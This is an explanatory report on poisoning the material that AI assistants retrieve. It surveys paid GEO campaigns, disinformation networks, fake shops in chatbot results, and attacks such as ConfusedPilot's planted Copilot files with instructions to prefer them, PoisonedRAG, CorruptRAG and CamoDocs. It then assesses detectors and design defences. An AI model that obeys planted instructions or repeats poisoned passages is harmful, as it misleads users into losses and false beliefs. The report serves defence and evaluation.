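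Researchers often choose topics with little existing content because they make cause and effect easier to see. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) places fictional products in 80 uncommon categories to limit interference from existing brands. This probably also makes manipulation more likely to succeed than it would be in a popular category.

Another problem for an attacker is that the questions with the least written about them are often ones that nobody asks. Few people will look up the Cactus Gravity Protocol unless they have already heard of it. The voids worth exploiting are those around things people do search for, such as a new product, a small company or an event that happened an hour ago.

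The choice of site matters too. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT cites only pages that its own search retrieved. Liu and colleagues wrote matched posts about five little-known places, and the post on a site that the tools often cited always appeared in answers first. Among sites that the tools rarely or never cited, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations in a week. Yet one article on Germain's personal site was enough. The age of his site or the lack of other material on his subject may explain the difference, but neither test can confirm this.

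A void can also fill without an attacker. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes Perplexity reporting a September 2025 Google search update that never happened. Both of its sources were apparently AI-generated articles on marketing agencies' blogs. *The AI Slop Loop* suggests that one system invented the update and others copied it. If so, this is a small real-world case of generated text returning to the corpus.

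Even human experts can add to the false support by citing fake studies. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it. Within weeks, several chatbots described the disease as real (Tangermann, *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*), and peer-reviewed papers later cited the studies. Smithsonian Magazine notes that the studies thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and that at least one stated outright that it was made up. Once real journals cite a fake study, a system that counts sources will find several.

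### Articles written for machines

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing web pages so that AI assistants retrieve and cite them. Some of it is ordinary marketing, such as putting a clear answer near the top of a page, but the same methods can promote things that don't exist.

The best-known example comes from a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026. Its makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web, as Bi and colleagues recount in the introduction to their study of invented brands. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. Marketplace mentions a similar case, in which a researcher's fake deodorant brand beat real products in ChatGPT's recommendations, but it doesn't explain the method, so this case is much harder to assess.

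These are demonstrations that imitate commerce. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a working business. They paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, noted which other clients the publishing accounts promoted, and searched for more accounts promoting those clients. They found thousands of accounts on three Chinese platforms, analysed 1,985 of them, and classified 466,357 of those accounts' articles as paid promotion.

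Only the two purchased articles are certain to be paid placements. The researchers inferred that the rest were paid from signs such as copied titles and several accounts promoting the same client on the same day. The case is still persuasive. The median account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers, so human readers can hardly have been the main audience.

The researchers then asked nine assistants the kind of shopping questions that the articles were written to answer. The assistants cited 1,580 distinct pages that could be retrieved and checked. The share that came from the network depends on the definition:

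| What counts as a network page | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by a known network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Also apparent copies on other sites | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The last definition includes genuine reviews and news. ChatGPT cited nothing that met either of the stricter definitions, so the paper's claim that every assistant cited the network's articles isn't established for ChatGPT. Wenxin's high share comes largely from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that, like Wenxin, belongs to Baidu.

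In a campaign paid for by a single client, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand from June 2024 to September 2026. Many of the articles presented the brand as the "king" in a supposed traditional ranking of makers. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as "king" and attributed the brand's claim to the title to commercial promotion.

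It is less clear whether clients benefit. In a separate set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named those clients without the articles, and some clients also had genuine coverage. Clients that published more were no more likely to be named. When Tang and colleagues asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, despite articles defending the company.

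Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictional research topic, and 13 posts appeared within 28 minutes. Within the next hour, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted terms. This result comes from one purchase and one assistant, so it shows only that the service can work.

This and the pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found on companies' websites make attempts at commercial manipulation the best-documented kind outside staged demonstrations. Their effect on answers is less well documented, and their effect on sales is barely documented.

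### New rules on manipulating AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search, Search Engine Journal reports. In its guide to AI features, Google also tells site owners that seeking inauthentic mentions is less helpful than it might seem. The tests by Liu and colleagues ended before the change, so they can't show whether it helped. The policies cover only Google's own search, so a page that violates them can still reach an assistant that uses another index.

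China is an early example of how the industry responds to scrutiny. After the Apollo-9 broadcast, the country's internet regulator named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. On the main Bilibili accounts that Tang and colleagues tracked, ranked lists fell from 50% of paid articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles framed as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall after the broadcast. The vendors may have been trying to avoid attention, or their clients may have wanted different kinds of articles.

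### Political campaigns and the Pravda dispute

Strong evidence shows that political groups try to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as the work of an American think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, including a hundred "reports", 73 of them within two days. Its creator was an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This shows the effort and money spent, but not that any chatbot changed its answers.

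More studies have examined the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a test of four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually while warning that the material was disputed or unverified.

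Much of the gap probably comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard started from falsehoods the network was known to have published, and some of its prompts assumed they were true or asked for help spreading them. The resulting rate measures how chatbots handle those falsehoods and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

The two groups also explain the citations differently. NewsGuard says the network floods the web so that chatbots will absorb its claims, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly on narrow questions that reliable outlets haven't covered. Their explanation fits the pattern in the Cactus Gravity tests, and it suggests that good reporting on those questions would help by giving chatbots something better to retrieve.

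But a data void doesn't rule out intent. The network's owners may well want to influence chatbots and succeed only on topics nobody else has written about. Citation counts can't show why someone published a page. They also can't show that a claim entered a model's training data, because a chatbot with web search can cite pages that weren't in that data.

### Fake shops and real losses

The clearest harm to users comes from fraud. When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and Next took it over, scammers set up copies of its website. Some of these fake shops appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, and people who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. The retailer's closure had left a data void, with few reliable results for searches people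 were making.

Researchers suspect poisoning in this case but haven't shown it. The scammers may have written pages specifically for chatbots, or ChatGPT may have found a convincing copy of a shop that had closed. The reports give no count of victims.

To measure how often people might encounter such shops, a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Small brands fared worst, which again fits the idea of a void.

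These figures measure exposure, not how many people bought anything. The "risky" category includes sellers of knock-offs as well as sites that impersonate real shops.

### Inside a company's own files

Company systems are harder to study from outside, so the main evidence is a demonstration. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's documents and messages. They added files with false business information to a test company's shared storage, and Copilot used them when other employees asked related questions. Some files also contained instructions to prefer them to other documents, a form of prompt injection that could keep correct files out of the answer.

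An ordinary employee without administrator rights could carry out the attack by saving a file where Copilot searches and the victim has permission to read it. Outsiders would first need access, such as through a stolen account or a document that someone saves for them. Company files also contain many data voids. For example, a single spreadsheet may be the only record of one region's sales.

Copilot could still give answers based on the file for a while after it was deleted. The researchers traced this to stored copies of retrieved material. Microsoft may have changed this behavior since 2024, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone has attacked a real company in this way.

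Public search tools can behave similarly. Liu and colleagues deleted all their main test articles after eleven days, but Doubao kept citing the Cactus Gravity posts for the remaining four days of the test. Someone who removes a planted document should therefore keep repeating the affected question for some days before assuming the answer is fixed.

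## How can poisoned or drifted material be detected?

Repeating a set of questions on a schedule can reveal that retrieval has started to drift, often before a customer complains.

### A fixed set of test questions

The operator writes a few hundred questions, records which passages answer each one, and runs the whole set every week or month. If Gᵢ is the set of correct passages for question i and Rᵢ is the set of top-k results, recall at k over n questions is:

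$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|G_i\cap R_i|}{|G_i|}$$

The operator can also compare today's results with the results R′ᵢ from last month:

$$\text{overlap@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|R_i\cap R_i'|}{k}$$

Suppose the shop has four test questions and retrieves five passages for each.

| Question | Correct passages | Found last month | Found this month | Results in both months |
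|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a laptop? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Can I return an opened box? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| What does the warranty cover? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| When will my order arrive? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 5 |

Recall was 100% last month and is now (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 62.5%. Overlap is 12/20, or 60%. The delivery question lost four of its five old results but kept the correct one, while the question about opened boxes lost only two results, including the correct one. Recall therefore comes closer to measuring harm, because overlap counts every lost result equally, whether or not it was correct. But overlap doesn't require anyone to label the correct passages, so the operator can also compute it on customers' real questions.

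Some change in overlap is normal. Many vector indexes search only approximately, so rebuilding one can change a few results even if the documents are identical. Rebuilding the index from the same documents and rerunning the test shows how much change to expect.

The pattern of the fall suggests where to look first:

| What happened | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores collapse on nearly every question | Questions and passages come from different embedding models | Whether re-embedding a few passages reproduces their stored vectors |
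| Both fall on one subject | New documents crowd out old ones | Whether the correct passages kept their scores but lost rank |
| Recall falls because passages have vanished | A deletion, a failed refresh or a change in chunking | Whether the text is still in the index |
| Overlap falls but recall holds | Routine updates, a new hub or a planted passage | Which passages are new to the results, and who wrote them |
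| Both hold but answers are wrong | An outdated source, or a model that misreads good passages | The passages behind the wrong answers, and their end dates |

The test set goes out of date. If the shop shortens its return period and nobody updates the test, a system with perfect recall is still retrieving the expired page. If other documents come to support the same answers, as happened with the LangChain files in *Still Fresh?*, a test that accepts only the original pages will also wrongly report a failure.

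A fixed test is also unlikely to reveal a targeted attack, because it would have to include the question the attacker chose. Most poisoning detectors therefore examine the retrieved passages or the model's response to them.

### Unusual wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of L words, it is:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

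Here p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of meaningless words has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can discard any passage above a cut-off.

Zou and colleagues considered this defence against their own attack, PoisonedRAG. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, judge it too weak to detect the planted text reliably. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, later found that a perplexity filter caught 59% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions but also flagged 70% of the clean ones. On HotpotQA, it caught 41% of the planted passages and flagged 70% of the clean ones. On both datasets, a flagged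 passage was therefore less likely to be planted than an unflagged one, probably because machine-written text tends to be predictable.

Attackers can also aim for natural wording. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 (standard deviation 12.7) for ordinary passages.

Cheng and colleagues' system, RAGuard, uses a finer version of the test. (An unrelated defence described below has the same name.) Their system retrieves 15 passages instead of 5, splits each one in half and computes the perplexity of both halves. It discards a passage if, compared with 1,000 random passages from the corpus, the difference between its halves is in the highest or lowest 2.5%, or the half with higher perplexity is in the highest 2.5%. The idea is that the part of a planted passage that matches the question often reads differently from its argument.

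This check alone caught 89% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, 65% on MS MARCO and 71% on HotpotQA. But Cheng and colleagues focused on white-box attackers, who tune the matching part of each passage to the retriever, which can make that part read unnaturally. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG uses the question itself as the matching part, so the two halves of its passages may look more alike.

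### Too close a match to the question

Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard also discards passages that are suspiciously similar to the question. With this check added, it caught 92 to 96% of PoisonedRAG's passages on the three datasets and flagged 3 to 10% of the clean ones. When GPT-4 or human writers reworded the planted text to look more ordinary, it still caught at least 92%.

There are reasons to doubt these results. The paper sets the similarity cut-off at the top 2.5% of scores among random passages from the corpus. In a corpus of 2.7 million, about 67,000 passages would normally exceed that cut-off for any question, including all 15 that the retriever returns. The check as described would discard every retrieved passage, so the researchers presumably set the cut-off differently.

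The reported accuracy is also surprisingly high. With this defence, GPT-3.5 answered 99.9% of the Natural Questions test correctly during the attack. Edemacu and colleagues measured 83% for GPT-3.5 on the same set of questions with no attack, though they gave it fewer passages.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is inconclusive. It puts accuracy at no less than 1 − e^(−ck), where c = ⅓(½ − x)²x and x is the poisoned share of the corpus multiplied by the share of poison that escapes the filters. The largest possible value of c is 1/162, so with five passages (k = 5) the guaranteed accuracy is never above about 3%. The proof also assumes that poison is no more common in the results than in the corpus, but a targeted attack makes it more common in the results.

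Edemacu and colleagues use a different measure of closeness in FilterRAG. A small language model reads the question q and one passage d, then writes an answer a. FilterRAG finds the words in the passage that resemble words in the question or the answer, and calculates:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{occurrences of matching words in }d}{\text{number of different words in }d}$$

By default, FilterRAG discards any passage with a density of 0.20 or above, where density is the number of occurrences of matching words divided by the number of different words in the passage. A planted passage with 12 occurrences and 40 different words has a density of 0.30 and would be discarded, while a legitimate passage with 8 occurrences and 80 different words has a density of 0.10 and would be kept.

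The next table shows how much the results for GPT-4 on MS MARCO depend on that cut-off. Without poisoning, the system answered 85% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time.

| Density cut-off | Planted share of the remaining text | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 32% | 46% |
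| 0.5 | 77% | 54% | 28% |

A strict cut-off removes much of the useful text along with the poison. ML-FilterRAG replaces the single cut-off with a small classifier that combines density with perplexity and other features. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, it answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 76% for FilterRAG. The paper's conclusion reports an accuracy loss of at most 0.2% relative to an unpoisoned system, but its results include losses of up to 16 percentage points for FilterRAG and 12 for ML-FilterRAG.

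Honest text can have a high density too. A short FAQ entry that repeats "How long do I have to return a laptop?" and answers it in one line looks much like a planted passage. A false claim in a long article with varied vocabulary would have a low density. Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, so their results don't show how often either error would occur elsewhere.

### Removing words or passages

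Some detectors change the input slightly and measure the effect. RAGMask, described in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), looks for a short stretch of text that accounts for most of a passage's similarity to the question. It retrieves more passages than it needs, divides each into stretches of equal length, and recalculates the similarity with each stretch hidden in turn. It then scores a cleaned version of every passage, ranks them by score, and keeps the best.

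For example, a planted passage might score 0.90 in full, 0.88 with its argument hidden and 0.55 with its opening words hidden. Those opening words are probably there to get the passage retrieved. A genuine passage that discusses returns throughout might score 0.85 in full and at least 0.80 whichever part is hidden.

This method has little to detect when the whole planted passage is on topic, as with the persuasive false passages on HotpotQA that needed no added text to match the question. It could also penalize a legitimate passage if only one of its sentences concerns the question.

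The other system called RAGuard removes entire passages. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever to rank false rewrites of a passage below the original. The model then answers the question with all five retrieved passages, and answers it five more times with one passage missing each time. Each passage i gets the score:

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

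Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and λ is 0.5. If removing a planted passage changes the answer from "a year" to "30 days", sᵢ might be 0.40 and ΔHᵢ 0.6, for a score of 0.90. An irrelevant passage scores near zero because removing it leaves the answer almost unchanged. The system discards the passage with the highest score.

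With 10% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attack succeeded on 10.1% of questions. That fell to 7.2% with the trained retriever alone and to zero with the removal step. But each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked, and zero successes in 33 could still mean a true rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues wrote their own false passages and haven't yet tested the system against PoisonedRAG.

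They also acknowledge two serious weaknesses. If two planted passages agree, removing either one leaves the false answer in place, so neither gets a high score. And if only one honest passage contains the answer, removing it changes the answer just as removing a planted one would. The system might therefore discard the shop's returns policy because no other passage contains the answer.

### Signals inside the model

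*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects answers that follow planted text by using the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a prompt. The researchers collected activations at the last word of the prompt, some from correct answers and some from answers that followed planted text. They trained a small neural network to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

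Across three datasets and five language models, the method caught 97 to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7% of the correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, while many other methods depend on several planted texts.

The operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have. Training also requires examples of successful attacks. The models were small and date from 2019 to 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

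It is also uncertain what the network learned to recognise. Tan and colleagues compared correct answers with answers chosen by an attacker, but did not include ordinary errors, such as an answer from an expired page. The activations may partly reflect a conflict between the passages and information stored in the model. If so, RevPRAG could do worse on a private fact that the model has not stored, such as a shop's returns policy.

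Token attribution asks which words in the passages had the most influence on the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of each token's embedding xᵢ with a gradient:

$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right\rVert_2$$

The detector TRACE looks for influential tokens, meaning those where a small change would greatly change the probability of an output y. It first sets y to a standard phrase that introduces an answer. It finds the most influential words in each passage, ignoring common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur in several passages. It then uses each of these words as y and repeats the search. If influential words recur again, it raises an alert. Those words often include the attacker's chosen answer, which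 gives an investigator a lead.

TRACE caught over 90% of attacks on nearly every model at its most sensitive setting, and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean questions at its most cautious. No single setting reliably did both. A balanced setting caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean questions.

TRACE raises more false alarms when honest passages agree with each other. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer. Across three models, TRACE flagged 39% of these clean cases. TRACE also isn't designed to catch attacks that use a single passage, such as CorruptRAG.

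TRACE and Kumar and colleagues' RAGuard miss nearly opposite kinds of attack. TRACE needs several passages that repeat the same answer, while RAGuard, which removes one passage at a time, works best when no other passage repeats the answer. Running both would catch more attacks but would also combine their false alarms, because legitimate answers can also appear in several passages or in only one.

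### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a corpus of one million passages contains 50 planted ones. A detector catches 95% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It raises about 47 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 in 200 alerts is correct.

If π is the planted share, t is the share of planted passages that the detector catches and f is the share of honest ones that it flags, the chance that an alert is correct is:

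$$P(\text{planted}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half the alerts to be correct in this corpus, the detector could flag only about 1 in 21,000 legitimate passages. None of the detectors above has a false positive rate close to that low.

Screening only retrieved passages changes the calculation because planted text is much more common in the results for a targeted question than in the corpus. In the table below, customers ask 10,000 questions, the system retrieves five passages for each, and planted passages fill all five places when the question is targeted.

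| What the detector screens | Planted share | True alerts | False alerts | Chance an alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 0.005% | 47 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Results, if 1 question in 1,000 is targeted | 0.1% | 47 | 500 | 9% |
| Results, if 1 question in 10 is targeted | 10% | 4,750 | 450 | 91% |
| Results, if half the passages are planted | 50% | 23,750 | 250 | 99% |

The last row matches the FilterRAG tests, in which Edemacu and colleagues planted half of the retrieved passages. That is a reasonable way to study a filter under attack, but an operator can't expect the same share of alerts to be correct on an ordinary day, and all of them are false if nobody asks a targeted question.

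Chen and colleagues make the same point about TRACE. At the balanced setting, if 10 questions in 10,000 are under attack, TRACE would raise about 9 true alerts and 1,300 false ones. They recommend using it to select cases for a closer check, not to block answers by itself. Even a detector that usually scores planted text higher than legitimate text may have no cut-off that works when attacks are this rare.

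The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A person can't keep reviewing hundreds of alerts a day for long. An automatic filter that drops 1% of honest passages does little harm if other passages say the same thing, but it can remove the only copy of a policy. The system has to screen search results while the customer waits, whereas it can scan the corpus overnight.

### Can drift be told apart from slow poisoning?

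Over several months, an attacker can make small edits that each look like routine maintenance. A fall in overlap would show that the results had changed, but not why. The detectors above don't solve this problem, because they check one set of passages or one answer at a time and keep no history of how the text changed.

Suppose the shop's staff keep a buying guide on a company wiki, and the assistant recommends one brand of laptop more and more often. The edit history might show that most of the changes came from one new account, or from several accounts active on the same days. Tang and colleagues used similar clues to link the accounts in a network of paid articles. But an honest employee who is responsible for a whole subject may also make most of the changes to it, and an attacker who has stolen a trusted colleague's account may not look suspicious. Many web pages also have no public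 edit history.

The direction of the changes is another clue. If 12 edits affect how the guide compares two brands and honest edits are equally likely to favour either one, the chance that at least 11 favour a particular brand is about 0.3%. Such a pattern isn't conclusive, because honest edits often share a direction. The brand may have improved its laptops, for example, and every correct edit about *Chevron* in 2024 would have reflected the Supreme Court's decision to overrule it.

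No good test can separate poisoned from drifted material by the text alone, because an attacker can write the same sentence that an honest editor would. The best available check is to compare the changed claim with something the editor doesn't control, such as a signed policy, a price database or a measurement. This shows whether the claim is true, but not whether a false one was deliberate. The immediate repair is the same in either case, so intent matters mainly for deciding whether to suspend the editor's account and review everything else the editor wrote.

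### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

The search for poisoned passages becomes much narrower once someone reports a wrong answer. RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the reported answer and uses specially written prompts to have a language model decide which of the retrieved texts are poisoned. The operator can then remove them.

Chen and colleagues reimplemented RAGForensics to compare it with TRACE. On three small language models, RAGForensics detected 85 to 99% of the attacks, while TRACE detected 95 to 100%. RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds per question and TRACE took 1 to 9. Chen and colleagues developed TRACE themselves, ran it at its most sensitive setting, and reported no false alarm rates for either system at that setting. RAGForensics's extra seconds matter little in an investigation that starts after a complaint.

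A detector's alerts are more trustworthy when it checks only answers that readers have reported as wrong, because planted text is more common among them. If planted text caused one in five reported errors, a detector that caught 95% of those cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be correct in about 96% of its alerts. However, this method misses any false answer that every reader believes, because nobody reports it.

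Tracing a wrong answer to the passages that caused it works only if the system records each answer's query and retrieved passages. The record must include the passages' text at the time, because an attacker could restore the original page before anyone looks. An investigator can then give the model one passage at a time and see which ones produce the wrong answer by themselves. Unlike removing one passage at a time, this can expose several planted passages that support each other, but it may miss a passage that misleads only in combination with others.

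The search can also lead to an expired policy that nobody planted, so the investigator has to check the passage's history before blaming anyone. The investigator can use the same records to find which other questions retrieved the passage and which customers need a corrected answer.

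## How can a system be built so that one bad document does little harm?

A well-designed system can limit the damage from a bad document even when detection fails. The company can limit who writes to the corpus, how many of the results can come from an outsider's text, and how much any one passage can change an answer or an agent's actions.

### Controlling what enters the corpus

The shop could let only a few employees edit its policies and have a second person approve each change before the software indexes it. It could keep support tickets and web pages, which outsiders write, in a separate index. It could also store each passage with its provenance (its source, author and last change), because chunking can separate a passage from the page that held this information. If someone steals an employee's account, the shop can then find and remove every passage written from that account.

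Separate indexes also let the system cap the share of results that come from outsiders. If it retrieves five passages and takes at least three from the reviewed policies, a fraudster who opens fifty tickets about laptop returns can fill only two places. But when the policies don't cover the question, at least three places go to useless passages, and the system may leave out the one ticket that explains a customer's problem.

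Review also delays corrections and can miss errors. While a corrected policy waits for approval, the assistant keeps answering from the old one. Waiting a day before indexing a wiki edit gives other editors time to revert vandalism, but it also holds back good corrections. A reviewer will notice garbled text more easily than a fluent sentence with the wrong return period.

In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed vector and embedding weaknesses among its ten main risks for language-model applications (Thornton, *Semantic Chameleon*, 2026). Its advice includes controlling access to the vector store and checking where data comes from. For agents, OWASP also treats memory poisoning as a threat and advises keeping each session's memory separate.

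This is mostly advice, and research on poisoning offers little evidence of how well it works. Thornton's experiments begin after the attacker has added documents to the corpus. So do those in *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies an attack that disguises planted text. Of the work that Mu and colleagues reviewed, 28.4% was on data poisoning attacks and 14.9% on general defence frameworks.

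The attacks on agents give some indirect evidence for write controls. Blocking user-written sites kept the planted Reddit text away from research agents, and MINJA can't reach other people's memories if each user has a separate one. The main argument for write controls is that text that never enters the corpus can't meet the retrieval condition. But the attack in *ConfusedPilot* needed only an ordinary employee's permission to save a file, so the controls have to be stricter than those on a typical shared drive.

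### Matching words as well as meaning

A system that scores passages by both BM25 and embeddings makes the attacker satisfy two different measures. Thornton tested this with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

Here v̂ is the embedding similarity and b̂ is the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each question. The weight α sets how much the embedding similarity counts.

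A planted passage tuned to the embedding model might share few words with the question, because the words that move its embedding toward the question's needn't appear in the question. If α is 0.5 and such a passage has v̂ = 1.0 and b̂ = 0.1, it scores 0.55. A genuine passage with v̂ = 0.8 and b̂ = 0.7 scores 0.75 and ranks above it.

Thornton's attack planted two documents, one that looked mostly harmless and one that carried harmful instructions, in a corpus of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. He counted an attack as retrieved if both documents reached the top five results. He counted it as an overall success only if they also stayed out of the results for most harmless questions, so that nobody would notice them.

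| Weight on embeddings (α) | Tuned to embeddings: retrieved | Tuned to embeddings: overall success | Tuned to both: retrieved | Tuned to both: overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no BM25) | 38% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |

Adding BM25 keyword search stopped all 50 attacks tuned to the embeddings alone. Adding keywords to the planted documents didn't make the attacks work again in any of 25 variations. But when Thornton tuned documents to match both the question's words and its embedding, the system retrieved them in all 25 trials.

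Thornton presents the remaining 20 to 44% as an improvement on 38%, but these are different measures. The comparable overall rate without BM25 is 6%. The stronger attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where reaching the top five is much easier, so the higher rate doesn't mean that adding BM25 made the system less safe. The experiments don't show how much protection remains against an attacker who knows about the BM25 score.

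Results were also less encouraging on a second corpus, a sample of Wikipedia articles, where the system retrieved both planted documents in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the system also retrieved the documents for nearly all the harmless questions. That would help an operator notice them, but it wouldn't protect people who asked questions before then.

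Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but 0.7 did better in his own results. It stopped the simpler attack just as completely and gave the stronger one its lowest success rate. He didn't measure how the weights affect ordinary search quality, which is probably a better basis for choosing them. Many systems already combine the two scores to improve search quality, so any security benefit takes little extra work.

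A short passage that contains the question itself, as in black-box PoisonedRAG, probably scores highly on both measures, so an attacker may not need any tuning.

### Do rerankers help?

A reranker reads the question and a passage together, so it can judge relevance more precisely than comparing two embeddings can. But a planted passage is written to be relevant, and copying the question into it makes it look even more relevant. Jung and colleagues compared a reranker with a simple filter that discards any passage containing a near-copy of the question. The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2026.

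| Attack | With a reranker | With a filter for copied questions |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 61% | 9% |
| CorruptRAG | 82% | 6% |
| Planted instruction | 71% | 6% |
| CamoDocs | 57% | 76% |

Most of these attacks still worked with the reranker in place. The main results give no rate for an undefended system, so they can't show whether the reranker helped a little or did harm. Reranking by date is also vulnerable, because an attacker can put any date on a planted page.

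The filter did far better against the three attacks that copy the question. Jung and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, though a shop with many FAQ entries might lose more, because FAQ entries are written to repeat customers' questions.

CamoDocs avoids the filter by leaving the question out of its documents. It mixes false text with true text on the same subject and relies on that subject to get the documents retrieved. With the filter in place and Llama-3.1-8B generating the answers, CamoDocs succeeded on 75% of HotpotQA questions but only 28% of MS MARCO questions. Its documents contain odd word choices that a person reviewing new files would probably notice, although an automatic filter based on a language model stopped few of the documents.

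### Answering from each passage alone

When a model reads all the passages in one prompt, a single planted passage can discredit the rest, as CorruptRAG does by calling the correct answer outdated. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can affect only the answer drawn from it.

A simplified vote shows how much protection this gives. Suppose five passages each produce one answer, and the most common answer wins. If a planted passage replaces a genuine one, the correct answer can lose a vote while the false one gains a vote, so the lead shrinks by two. With c planted passages, the answer is certain to survive if:

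$$\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}>2c$$

The next table shows the worst case, where every planted passage replaces one that supported the correct answer.

| Votes before the attack | Lead | After one planted passage | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 to 0, with three passages that don't answer | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

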